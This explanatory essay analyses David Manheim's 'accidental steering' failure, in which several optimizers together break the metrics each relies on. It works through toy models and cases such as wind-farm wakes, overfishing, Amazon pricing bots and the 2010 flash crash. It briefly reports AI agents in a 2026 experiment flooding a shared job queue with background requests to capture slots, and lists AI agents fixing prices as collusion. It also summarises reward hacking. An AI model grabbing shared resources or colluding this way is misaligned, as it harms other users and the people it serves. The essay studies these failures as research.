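# Accidental steering: how several optimizers can together break the measures each relies on

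## Manheim's paper and the single-agent failures it builds on

Accidental steering is a failure that can arise when several people, organisations or computer programs act on the same system at once. Each steers by a measure that works well when the others are not acting. Together, they unintentionally move the system to a point where at least one of these measures stops tracking what its user wants. The term comes from David Manheim, a policy researcher who works on AI safety. His paper *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists it as the first of five failures, extending earlier work on a single agent that trusts an imperfect measure.

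*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a company that wants to sell electricity from wind. The company records wind speeds at many sites, models how much power a windmill at each would yield, and builds where the yield is highest. One windmill barely disturbs the air, but a great many slow the wind across the region, so records made before they were built no longer predict what the company will earn.

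If the same windmills are divided among ten companies, each company correctly calculates that its own few will hardly affect the wind. The wind still slows just as much as before, but no company predicts this because each model leaves out the other nine companies.

Something close to this happened in Texas. The Roscoe wind farm opened in March 2008, and another farm, Loraine, began operating upwind of it in November 2009, with some turbines less than 300 metres away. Using a third farm nearby as a control, Lundquist, DuVivier and colleagues, in *Costs and Consequences of Wind Turbine Wake Effects*, estimated that Loraine cut Roscoe's output by 5% on average. They put the lost sales for 2011 to 2015 at about $3.7 million, plus or minus $2.4 million. Denser building would spread the problem. Borgers, Meyers and van Lipzig (2025), in *Energy production and inter-farm wake losses in future North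 Sea wind farms*, project that if wind capacity in the North Sea reaches 92 gigawatts, 25 of the 69 farms running in 2024 could lose more than 5% of their annual production (cited in Quiñones, Siguenza-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026, *Wake effects in a 100 GW North Sea offshore wind scenario*).

### Goals, metrics and Goodhart's law

Here, an agent is any person, organisation or program that changes a system to raise some measure. Its goal, written $G$, is what the agent or whoever deployed it wants. For the wind company, that might be power sold over the life of the windmills. Manheim and Garrabrant treat $G$ as a function that assigns a number to every possible state of the system. The agent lacks the information to compute $G$, so it acts on a function it can compute, called the metric or proxy and written $M$, such as the model's power estimate for a site.

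Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody uses it to steer towards that goal. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when the authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the popular wording, in which a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Donald Campbell noticed the problem independently, as Manheim points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), and may have done so first.

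Overoptimization is the harmful extreme of this, where an agent pushes the metric so far that further gains do nothing for the goal or damage it. The metric can be a good measure up to that point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI training goes wrong, describes the usual course. Developers train a model on a score that stands in for the quality of its answers. At first, answers improve as the score rises. Later, the model reaches kinds of output where superficial features dominate the score, and higher scores stop going with better answers.

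### Four ways for a metric to fail one agent

"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms, and they call for different repairs. The 2019 paper lists four that can trip up an agent acting alone.

The regressional failure needs nothing but noise. Let the metric be the goal plus a random error:

$$M = G + \text{normal}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

An agent that picks the option with the highest $M$ picks for a high $G$ and for a lucky error at the same time. Suppose goal and error are independent, both normally distributed around zero, with equal variance. An option that scores 2 then has an expected true value of 1, and an option that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. So the disappointment grows from 1 to 3 as the selection gets harsher. The goal still rises, which makes this the mildest of the four failures, but no choice of inexact metric avoids it. Height, for instance, helps in basketball,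 yet a random seven-foot person would probably play worse than the best player, who is shorter. (That example comes from Scott Garrabrant, by way of *Some possible multi agent goodhart interactions*, a draft that Manheim posted on the forum LessWrong.)

Extremal failures happen when optimization pushes the system into a range where nobody has observed it. They come in two kinds. In model insufficiency, the agent's approximation leaves out something that is negligible in the ordinary range but dominates outside it. Suppose $x$ units of fertiliser raise a crop by $x - x^2/400$. A farmer who has tried only small doses sees almost a straight line, since ten units add 9.75. At 200 units, the straight line predicts a gain of 200, but the actual gain is 100, and any further fertiliser lowers the yield. The true relationship did not change, but the farmer had seen too little of it to notice the curve.

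In a regime change, by contrast, the relationship itself is different beyond some point. An agent can learn the rule for the observed region perfectly and still go wrong on the other side. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

$$G=\begin{cases}M+x & \text{where } M\le a\\ M+y & \text{where } M>a\end{cases}$$

The goal equals the metric plus a fixed amount, which is $x$ below the boundary $a$ and $y$ above it. If $y$ is smaller than $x$, an agent that crosses the boundary suddenly loses $x-y$, which it could not have predicted from its data. This case is mild because a higher metric still means a higher goal beyond the drop. The relationship can also reverse, so that actions that used to help now hurt. An everyday example of a relationship that changes at a boundary is the one between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere.

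The causal failure occurs when an agent's intervention in the system breaks the link between metric and goal. Someone who sees that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow makes this mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three ways it can happen. An agent may act on a shared cause. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skill changes one of the things that made two tests agree, so a pupil's result on one now predicts the other less well. An agent may also act on an intermediate step between goal and metric, which raises the metric without affecting the goal. Or it may set the metric directly, like a teacher who alters the grades.

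The windmills are an example of this last kind of failure, causal failure, which the two papers describe slightly differently. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that an agent's action can be enough to cause it, even if the agent understands the system. The 2019 paper attributes it to a model that represents the causes incorrectly. The distinction is minor with one builder but matters more with ten, because a company can understand perfectly how windmills slow the wind and still not know how many its neighbours are about to build.

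### From a forum draft to a journal article

Manheim and Garrabrant's classification included a category called adversarial Goodhart, for cases in which another agent with different goals spoils the metric. They remarked that there were further dynamics to explore, and Manheim tried to explore them in a draft on LessWrong. He opened it with a request for feedback and listed, under the heading "5 Ways Multiple Agents Ruin Everything", the five modes that he kept in the final paper. He hoped the list was exhaustive and free of overlaps, but was sure of neither. Most of the examples involved people, and he had not yet turned any of them into formal models.

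A preprint followed on 26 October 2018 under another title, *Overoptimization Failures and Specification Gaming in Multi-agent Systems* (Manheim, 2018). In it, Manheim still said it was unclear whether the list was complete. The journal received the reworked paper on 28 February 2019 and published it on 5 April. By then he had added small mathematical models and was more confident, calling the list "conceptually complete", but with three limits. The examples mostly concern two parties, or several individually harmless ones, and so miss schemes in which agents manipulate others indirectly. The list omits other factors that can compound a bad metric, such as a crime-prediction system that sends police to a district and then learns from the extra crime they find there. It also excludes failures that do not involve pushing a metric too far, such as biased training data. The paper does not prove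 that the list is complete, and the earlier uncertainty seems more justified.

Manheim wrote the paper to get designers to think about these failures before deploying systems that would interact, and to urge policymakers to be cautious. It was also a reply to people who thought it was too early to worry about AI safety. Manheim argued that multi-agent failures were already happening with the narrow systems of the day, largely unnoticed.

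Manheim defines multi-agent optimization failure broadly. It occurs when the actions of one or more other agents lead an agent that can do well in some circumstances to behave in a way that harms its own outcome. Either its metric no longer lines up with its goal, or the relationship it had learned between actions, metric and goal has changed. The other agents may be hostile or well-meaning, and the system as a whole doesn't have to fail. In a simulation of January 2013 by Lundquist and colleagues, the two Texas farms together produced more power than Roscoe would have produced alone, while Roscoe's own output fell by 8%.

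Roscoe does not quite fit the definition, though, because under it the agent's own behaviour must harm the agent. Roscoe's existing turbines kept producing electricity, only less of it. An owner who trusted the wind record from before 2009 and added a row of turbines that never paid for themselves would fit exactly.

### Why such failures look unavoidable

Manheim argues that the world is so large that any agent, human or machine, has to work with a simplified model of it. Even the game of Go has more branches than the universe has atoms. Demski and Garrabrant go further in *Embedded Agency* (2019), arguing that an agent that is part of the world must rely on a model that fits inside the world it describes. Manheim also cites a theorem by Conant and Ashby, from which he concludes that control must be imperfect whenever the system is more complex than the controller's model of it. This claim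 is stronger than his argument needs, and it is doubtful as a general rule. The parts a model omits matter only if they affect the goal, and a thermostat keeps a room warm while representing almost nothing about the room.

Manheim uses Texas Hold'em poker to show how quickly other agents complicate things. Without betting, two players can face roughly three trillion combinations of cards, and a third player multiplies that by about a thousand. A simplified two-player game with betting is about as large as a four-player game without it. Each bet also gives real or misleading information about hidden cards, so good players have to model what their opponents believe, including what their opponents believe about them.

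In a follow-up post, *Multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, Manheim objects that the standard game-theoretic treatment of such situations avoids the difficulty by assuming that agents are ideally rational and know one another's objectives. Practical systems often simplify more crudely, by treating all other agents' behaviour as noise or assuming that none of them are hostile.

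Then optimization makes the model worse. An agent learns from the states it has seen, and its model is least reliable far from them. But the more an agent optimizes, the more it changes the system, and every other agent is changing it too. Wind planning again supplies an illustration. Quiñones and colleagues compared three fast models, of the kind engineers use to plan farms, with a much more detailed simulation of the air over the North Sea. All three gave higher average wind speeds in every month, and the gap was widest, at 0.6 to 0.7 metres per second, some 10 to 40 kilometres downstream of the new farms. At that distance the turbines may well be somebody else's. (The detailed simulation is itself a model, if a better one.)

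All this makes a good case that models will err, particularly about other agents, but it doesn't establish how often they will err or how much damage the errors will do. A model can contain many errors that never matter, and a regional wind estimate that is 2% too high may ruin nobody. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which draws on Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, states that they do not imply that every proxy is harmful or that stronger optimization is always worse. Both depend on the measure, the available choices and the environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) provides a formal counterpart. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy is specified in astronomical detail, but for an agent of sufficiently limited capability there is always some proxy that improves on the status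 quo.

Manheim judged the failures seen by 2019 to be "minimally disruptive", but expected them to get worse as systems grew more complex and more numerous. Anthropic, which develops AI agents, says in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that an increase in real-world interactions between agents is imminent, but that there is still a lot of uncertainty about what those interactions will look like at scale.

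### The five failure modes

The paper sorts the ways in which agents can go wrong through one another into five modes:

1. Accidental steering: several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and so bring about one of the single-agent failures.
2. Coordination failure: agents clash, for example by spending heavily to win a resource from each other, although their goals are potentially compatible.
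3. Adversarial misalignment: an opponent exploits the gaps in a victim's model of how the opponent can influence the system, as a chess program does when it chooses the openings its rival plays worst.
4. Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent plants false evidence in the data from which a victim learns, or hides true evidence from it.
5. Goal co-option: an opponent gains control of the system on which a victim runs or relies, and uses it to change what the victim does.

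Only the last three need an opponent. In a follow-up post, Manheim singles out the other two, accidental steering and coordination failure, as a worry for AI alignment because agents can fail in these ways even when they are trying to cooperate.

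## The definition and its two models

Under Manheim's definition, accidental steering occurs only when an unanticipated change triggers one of the single-agent failures. Agents may surprise one another every day without meeting this definition, as long as their metrics keep tracking their goals.

Manheim changed the wording of the definition between versions. In the forum draft, *Some possible multi agent goodhart interactions*, one agent alters the system in a way that another did not anticipate, and the second agent, which Manheim calls the "victim", suffers the failure. The preprint refers to "agents" in the plural and does not mention a victim. In the final wording, any of the agents who made the change can be the one that did not anticipate it. This wording fits ten wind companies that slow the wind for one another much better than the draft does, because each company both causes the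 problem and suffers from it.

A drawback of the 2019 wording is that it is somewhat vague about who has to be harmed. In the draft, the same agent was both surprised and harmed. The 2019 wording requires only that some agent be surprised and that a failure follow. Manheim's broader definition of a multi-agent failure, in which an agent's behaviour harms its own outcome, suggests that both should happen to the same agent.

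### Shared goals and untouched factors

Manheim adds that closely related goals can make these failures worse, even if the goals are aligned. Suppose nine agents each push a system by 4 units. If they all push in the same direction, it moves by 36. If each agent picks one of two opposite directions by tossing a coin, most of the pushes cancel and the typical displacement (the root mean square) is only 12. Agreement reduces conflict, but it also removes the cancellation that limited the total movement. Effects can also add up when the goals aren't identical, as when a farmer who wants irrigation water and a town that wants drinking water both draw down the same river.

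Agents with a common goal also have good reason to tell one another what they are doing, but Manheim's remark applies to those that don't share this information.

He also says that, without coordination, such agents are likely to find it easier and more rewarding to manipulate factors that nobody else is manipulating yet. If one manager has already cut a firm's delivery times as far as they will go, the next will look at packaging or stock levels instead. So the agents spread out over many factors, and the combination can become extreme even though no single factor does. Suppose nine independent, normally distributed factors are each at least one standard deviation above average. Each is that high about 16% of the time, but all nine are that high together only about once in 16 million observations, so nobody's records are likely to contain such a case.

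Model insufficiency is also harder to avoid with two agents, because the model can omit a term that neither agent could have found alone. Suppose a system's output is $x + y - xy/5$, where one agent controls $x$ and the other controls $y$. As long as $y$ is zero, the first agent sees output rise by one unit for each unit of $x$, however large $x$ gets. The second agent learns the same about $y$ when $x$ is zero. Each correctly concludes that 10 units of its own factor, with the other at zero, will produce 10 units of output. When both go to 10, the output is 0. Larger trials of one factor with the other at zero would not have revealed the $xy$ term, whereas the lone farmer in the fertiliser example could have discovered the curve by trying larger doses.

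### Model 1.1: Group Overoptimization

The forum draft gave two verbal examples of accidental steering. In one, several harmless influences combine to push a system into an extreme state or a regime change. The other is the remark about untouched factors. Manheim later added a small model for each example, which he describes as deliberately simplified toy models.

Model 1.1 has a boundary, $a$. Agent $i$ can push the system by an amount $\alpha_i$. Each $\alpha_i$ is smaller than $a$, but their sum is larger, so the agents can cross the boundary together although none can do it alone. The metric and the goal are related by

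$$M_i=\begin{cases}G_i & \text{where } M_i\le a\\ M_i(a)-G_i & \text{where } M_i>a\end{cases}$$

The notation is awkward because the equation gives the metric in terms of the goal, when the interesting question is what happens to the goal. $M_i(a)$ also looks like a function of the boundary, although Manheim and Garrabrant treat a metric as a function of the system's state. It is most sensibly read as the metric's value at the boundary, which is $a$. Solving for the goal then gives $G_i=M_i$ up to $a$, and $G_i=a-M_i$ beyond it.

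If $a=10$ and each agent adds 4 to a shared metric, two agents bring both the metric and the goal to 8. A third agent raises the metric to 12, but the goal falls to $10-12=-2$, which is lower than before any agent acted.

The preprint had a milder version, in which the goal beyond the boundary is $M_i+x$ for a constant $x$. This is nearly the same as Manheim and Garrabrant's equation for a single agent's regime change. If $x$ is $-6$, three agents get a goal of 6 and a fourth brings it back up to 10, so the agents can make up the loss by pushing harder. In the 2019 version, pushing harder makes things worse, which is closer to what people usually mean by overoptimization.

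Manheim says that each agent alone "does not (or cannot)" trigger the failure. Model 1.1 assumes the stronger condition, that it cannot. An agent may still be able to prevent the failure by staying out. With three agents, any one of them could do so, because the other two would reach a total of only 8. With four agents, the total is 16, and it is still 12 if one withdraws. The withdrawal makes the failure less severe but doesn't prevent it, so it becomes hard to say which agent caused it.

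### Model 1.2: Catastrophic Threshold Failure

In Model 1.2, each agent controls its own variable, $x_i$, and measures nothing else:

$$M_i=x_i,\qquad G_i=\begin{cases}a+\sum_j x_j & \text{where } \sum_j x_j\le T\\ a-\sum_j x_j & \text{where } \sum_j x_j>T\end{cases}$$

The boundary is now the threshold $T$, which applies to the total of all the agents' actions. The constant $a$, which used to mark the boundary, is now only the value of the goal when no agent acts. If $a=0$, $T=10$ and each agent's action is 4, the value of the goal is 8 with two agents and $-12$ with three. The table compares this with Model 1.1, whose boundary is also set at 10.

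| Agents adding 4 each | Metric in Model 1.1 | Goal in Model 1.1 | Each metric in Model 1.2 | Goal in Model 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | −2 | 4 | −12 |
| 4 | 16 | −6 | 4 | −16 |

The two models differ more in their metrics than in their goals. In Model 1.1, an agent that has added 4 and reads 12 has good evidence that someone else is acting too, even if it knows nothing about the boundary. In Model 1.2, an agent that has added 4 reads 4 whatever the others do. Below the threshold, each extra unit of $x_i$ raises the goal by exactly one, so the metric is accurate in the ordinary sense, and measuring $x_i$ more carefully would not reveal the problem.

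Manheim introduces Model 1.2 with the remark about untouched factors, but the equation captures only half of it. Each agent works on separate variables that the others cannot see. But every variable has the same effect on the goal, so nothing in the model makes an untouched one more rewarding. The variables interact only through the total.

### Ignorance rather than conflict

No agent in Model 1.2 gains from overshooting. The goal depends on the sum over all agents, so it has the same value for each of them. Economists study such groups as teams, which Radner (2018) defines in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different variables and may act on different information. Manheim's agents have common interests and control different variables, but they may not share beliefs or even know that they belong to a team.

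Now suppose each agent has full information, so it knows $T$ and sees what the others are doing, and can set its own $x_i$ to any amount from zero upwards. If the total is below $T$, any agent can raise it to $T$, and everyone gains. If the total is above $T$, any agent that is contributing something can cut back, and everyone gains. At exactly $T$, the goal has its highest possible value, $a+T$. Every equilibrium (a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own action) therefore has a total of exactly $T$. Three agents at 4 each are not in equilibrium, because any one of them could cut back to 2 and raise the goal from $-12$ to 10.

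This would not hold if each agent kept what it claimed. Suppose each agent gets its claim from a shared pool when the total is within the threshold, and everyone gets nothing when it isn't. If the others claim more than the threshold, an agent gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to hold back. Overshooting can then be an equilibrium even among agents who know everything. Model 1.2 rules this out by giving all agents the same payoff.

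### Which missing fact does the damage?

The agents might not know $T$, how many of them there are, or what the others are doing. An agent that knows $T$ needs only one of the other two facts. Suppose $T$ is 10 and there are three agents, all of whom know $T$. If they also know their number, they can reach the right total without watching each other by contributing a third of 10 each, provided they all think of dividing equally. If they don't know their number but can see the running total, they can act in turn and stop at 10. If they have neither fact, they can overshoot, because an agent that believes it is alone has no reason to worry about adding 4.

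Ignorance of $T$ is different because it isn't particular to groups. A single agent controlling all three variables would be just as badly off if it didn't know $T$, because the goal rises steadily, with no warning, until the total passes $T$. That would be an ordinary regime change. Accidental steering also requires ignorance of the other agents.

*Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty* (Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter, 2022) helps to separate the two kinds of ignorance, though its players kept their own takings. The researchers put 318 students into groups of six, and each student claimed tokens from a shared account. If the group's total exceeded a threshold, nobody earned anything in that round. Some groups knew the threshold was 100. For them, the best equal claim and the symmetric equilibrium were both 100/6, or about 16.7 tokens each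 (16 in practice, because students could claim only whole tokens).

Without communication, these groups claimed 16.49 tokens per person on average, which is within the limit, but they still overshot in 23% of rounds because the claims varied too much, with a standard deviation of 4.38. When the students could exchange text messages for 90 seconds before each round, the average was almost the same, at 16.28, but the standard deviation fell to 0.91 and the groups overshot in only 5% of rounds. The students already knew the threshold and the group size, so what they learned from the messages was mainly what the others were about to do. The messages may also have made some students less greedy.

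For other groups, the threshold was 50, 100 or 150 with equal probability, and the students learned which only after claiming. Without messages, the groups overshot in 62% of rounds if they knew the odds and in 55% if they didn't. With messages, the figures were 45% and 36%. Even a group that claimed 100 in total, which earns the most on average, would overshoot a third of the time.

But uncertainty about the threshold also brought back the conflict that Model 1.2 leaves out. Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues calculate that players who care only about their expected earnings end up claiming 25 each, a total of 150, because each keeps all of any extra claim while all six bear the added risk. With Model 1.2's shared payoff, $a=0$ and the same three thresholds, a total of 50 gives a goal of 50 for certain, a total of 100 gives 33 on average, and a total of 150 gives $-50$. A well-coordinated team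 would therefore stop at 50 and never overshoot. A badly coordinated team could get stuck at 100, where no member with an equal share can cut back far enough alone to make cutting worthwhile. So agents can cope with an unknown threshold if they know one exists and can act together.

Knowing the number of agents seems less valuable when the threshold is unclear. Kidwai and de Oliveira (2020), in *Threshold and Group Size Uncertainty in Common-pool Resources*, varied both kinds of uncertainty in an experiment. Reducing uncertainty about group size from high to low raised earnings when people had a fairly good idea of the threshold, but not when they had a poor one. This agrees with the reasoning above, since a head count is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to divide. However, removing uncertainty about group size altogether lowered expected earnings, which doesn't fit that reasoning.

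Theory does not yet explain such results. *Group Size and Threshold Uncertainty in Common-Pool Resource Dilemmas* (Brookins and Watts, 2025) derives the possible equilibria when both the size of the resource and the number of users are random. Data from two experiments did not support its predictions. Brookins and Watts attribute most of the gap to pessimism among the players, which their model leaves out.

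### What the models leave out

Both of Manheim's models describe a single moment. They contain no rule for how agents respond to what they see, and that rule can matter as much as the information. Suppose three agents in Model 1.2 know that $T$ is 10 and can see one another's last move, which each assumes the others will repeat. From 4 each, all three cut back to 2, and the total drops to 6. Each then sees room for 4 more and goes up to 6, which brings the total to 18. They all drop to zero, then each contributes the full 10, for a total of 30. After that the total alternates between 0 and 30 forever. If they had moved one at a time, the first to cut back would have brought the total to 10, and they could have stayed there.

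The models also leave out the time recovery takes. In Model 1.2, agents who cut the total from 12 to 10 get the full benefit back at once, as if a collapsed fish stock returned the day the boats stayed in port. Economists have modeled shared resources over time. In one model, by Botelho, Dinar and colleagues, the users' decisions determine how long the game lasts. If users know in advance the stock level below which the damage is irreversible, the only symmetric equilibrium is also the best way to use the resource, and the resource survives.

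Above all, Manheim assumes the break that his models illustrate. Both models show that agents can together cross a boundary that none would cross alone, but neither is evidence that a particular fishery or market has such a boundary, or that the goal would drop by $2T$ there, as it does in Model 1.2. Accidental steering can also happen without a sharp boundary. In the example with $x+y-xy/5$, output changes smoothly everywhere, yet two agents with accurate models of their own factors still end up with no output.

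## Telling accidental steering apart from similar failures, case by case

Manheim illustrates accidental steering with several real cases, but he spends only a sentence or two on each. His definition gives three tests for judging them:

- Joint cause: no agent would have caused the failure alone.
- Surprise: at least one agent did not anticipate the joint effect.
- Broken metric: a measure that some agent relied on stopped tracking that agent's goal.

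A case can pass all three tests even when ignorance isn't the cause. For example, a collapse in fish stocks may surprise fishermen who would have caused it even if they had foreseen it. It therefore helps to ask whether the failure would still happen if everyone knew everything, including what the others were about to do. If it would, the cause is the agents' incentives, and more information won't help much.

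The table applies these questions to five cases, and to a case of price-fixing for contrast.

| Case | Joint cause | Surprise | Broken metric | Persists under full knowledge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfishing | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Often | Depends on the fishery |
| Amazon book prices, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Accidental steering, with little harm |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Accidental steering, perhaps with an adversary |
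| Declining research methods | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly incentives |
| Flooded job queue, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Mostly contention over resources |
| AI agents fixing prices, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Collusion |

### Overfishing

In Manheim's example, groups in several regions each catch local fish, which they can see. When the combined catch passes a threshold, the whole population collapses and recovers very slowly. The example is close to Model 1.2 and passes all three tests. But Manheim adds that such groups are typically selfish rather than collaborating, which he thinks makes the dynamics more extreme. Selfishness is also a second possible cause of the collapse.

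Suppose ten fleets fish the same stock. One more boat earns its owner 10 a year but depletes the fish enough that every fleet, including the owner's, loses 3. The owner gains 7 overall and sends the boat, although the ten fleets together lose 20. Owners would do this even if they all knew the figures. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons.

A commenter on Manheim's follow-up post made this objection, saying that overfishing would still happen even if everyone knew exactly what it would do. The commenter accepted that Manheim's agents, unlike those in the classic tragedy, don't know what the others are doing, but expected that somebody had already studied that situation too. Manheim agreed that a lot of related work existed, especially in economics and public policy. He added that game theorists had told him their solutions were fragile to very minor changes in a problem. He did not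 respond to the fishing example.

The commenter's claim is right about the ten fleets but doesn't hold for every fishery. If the stock collapses at a known point, as in the model by Botelho, Dinar and colleagues, a fleet whose next boat would destroy the stock has a good reason to keep that boat in port. Knowledge therefore helps most when there is a sharp threshold, and least when each boat does a little damage, mostly to others. A real fishery may have both problems. It counts as accidental steering only to the extent that the fleets would cut back if they could see the total catch.

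### Two booksellers on Amazon

In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices and describes the pattern he found in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

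If $p_n$ is bordeebook's price after $n$ rounds, then

$$p_{n+1}=0.9983\times 1.270589\times p_n\approx 1.268\,p_n$$

The price rose by almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days. Prices grow without limit whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than one, and shrink towards zero if it is less than one. Since profnath undercut its rival by only 0.17%, a bordeebook markup of just 0.2% would also have made prices grow without limit, though more slowly.

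The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath dropped its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. Under the same two rules, the price would have taken about 51 days to climb back to the peak.

Neither rule could have pushed prices this high against a rival with a fixed price. Eisen guesses that profnath wanted to offer the cheapest new copy, and that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a margin to cover buying profnath's copy if someone ordered it. Both rules kept their intended price ratios. But being the cheapest wins customers at $100 and not at $1.7 million, so keeping the ratio no longer helped make a sale. Either seller would presumably have changed its rule if it had known about the other's, so full knowledge would have ended the failure.

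It is less clear that these programs were optimizers, since multiplying a number by 1.270589 involves no search. Manheim's definition covers the case rather easily because it makes no assumption about how an agent learns or optimizes. A better reason to include it is that each seller chose a rule to make money and left it running, which makes the seller the agent and the program a tool. The harm was small, since the sellers lost only the chance to sell a book for a few weeks.

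### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. According to the edited summary of their findings in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The group's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

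The program used trading volume as a proxy for liquidity, the amount that can be traded without a large change in price. Markets with heavy trading usually have many willing buyers, but that afternoon high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very rapidly and hold little, were buying contracts and reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts and kept only about 200. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone allowed the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

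But the fast traders accounted for only slightly more than a third of all trading between 2:41 and 2:44. Without them, the program would have aimed to sell about a third less, which would still have been extremely fast.

The seller's own history is better evidence that the choice of metric mattered. In an earlier sale, the same group had combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. If the group had known what its program would do in such a nervous market, it could have used the slower method again, and it had a financial reason to do so. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, conclude that such a crash can be extremely costly for a large seller that trades in a single market. The seller therefore probably suffered from the effect it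 had misjudged, as Manheim's broader definition requires.

A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically because prices had moved too far, and a significant number of firms then withdrew from the market. One withdrawal would hardly have mattered, but together they left so few buyers that some shares sold for a penny. This half of the crash passes the joint-cause test, but it is doubtful that it passes the broken-metric test. The pauses protected the firms that used them, and the losses fell on other people who still had orders in the market. (The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.)

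Later research mostly supports the regulators' account of the futures market. *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same main title, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined E-mini trades by account over four days. The fast traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Together, they and the slower intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of the 75,000 on sale. Behaviour that had been harmless for three days thus became harmful in combination with the sale, as one would expect from accidental steering. However, this support is not independent, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC and the regulators had based part of their account on an early version of the paper.

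Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) provide a more independent check of the regulators' explanation in *The Flash Crash*. They analysed all the orders as well as the completed trades, and found the explanation consistent with the data. They also found that the public feed reported trades in a large share fund with growing delays, which reached up to 90 seconds. They could not tell whether the delays frightened traders away or merely resulted from the rush of trading.

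The case may also have involved an adversary. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead others. The CFTC alleged that he had "directly contributed" to the crash, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The plea summary in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* covers his trading from 2009 to 2014 and illicit gains of at least $12.8 million, but doesn't mention the crash. Authorities were still saying that his trades had helped start the crash when a judge spared him jail in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*.

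Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and the imbalances such orders create had little or no effect on later prices. But they concede that nobody can rule out a reaction to his orders by some algorithms. Manheim places spoofing in financial markets under his fourth failure mode, input spoofing and filtering. If Sarao's orders did matter, the crash belongs under both that mode and accidental steering, because the seller's program would have misread volume no matter who first unsettled the market.

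### Declining research methods

Manheim's other human example is a 2016 model by Smaldino and McElreath. He cites it as showing accidental steering in academic statistics, where researchers find new ways to degrade statistical rigour. He also mentions a more general model by Braganza, in which agents compete on a metric while serving a goal that society shares. The agents develop new strategies that together subvert that goal.

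The competition in Braganza's model suggests that incentives cause much of the harm. If a careful researcher publishes two papers a year, a careless one publishes four, and universities hire whoever has published more, the careful researcher will lose the job even if she understands exactly how careless work harms science. One careless laboratory can also mislead its readers on its own, so only the decline of a whole field passes the joint-cause test.

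Research can also go wrong through ignorance alone. Suppose that twenty laboratories independently test the same false idea, each using a careful method that gives a false positive 5% of the time. There is a 64% chance that at least one gets a positive result. If only that laboratory publishes, readers who don't know about the other nineteen will trust the result far too much, even though no laboratory cheated and each test had the stated error rate. This would be accidental steering, because full knowledge of the other tests would correct the error. A decline in rigour is a different problem, and incentives explain it better.

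### A flooded queue and a price agreement

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up background programs that asked for a slot 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

This could be simple contention. Suppose the system divides a fixed number of slots among agents in proportion to their requests. Ten agents that each ask once per second get a tenth of the slots each. If one of them asks 30 times per second, its share rises to 77%. If all ten do, each gets a tenth again, but the system has to handle 300 requests per second instead of 10. An agent that knows all this still has a reason to ask more often. Manheim has a model of this kind under coordination failure, his second mode. In the model,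 agents get a resource in proportion to what they spend on capturing it, which leaves them less for using it.

If the flood of requests also slowed the system down, the agents reduced the number of slots as well as competing for them. Accidental steering would then be part of the explanation, at least if they hadn't expected the slowdown. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system would have accepted without the flood, so we can't tell from the figure of 117 whether this happened. Contention seems the better explanation, because it accounts for why the agents kept sending requests.

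Anthropic's explanation is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a shared code project the same name. Such similarity makes a joint effect larger, but it does not show whether the agents lacked information or had bad incentives.

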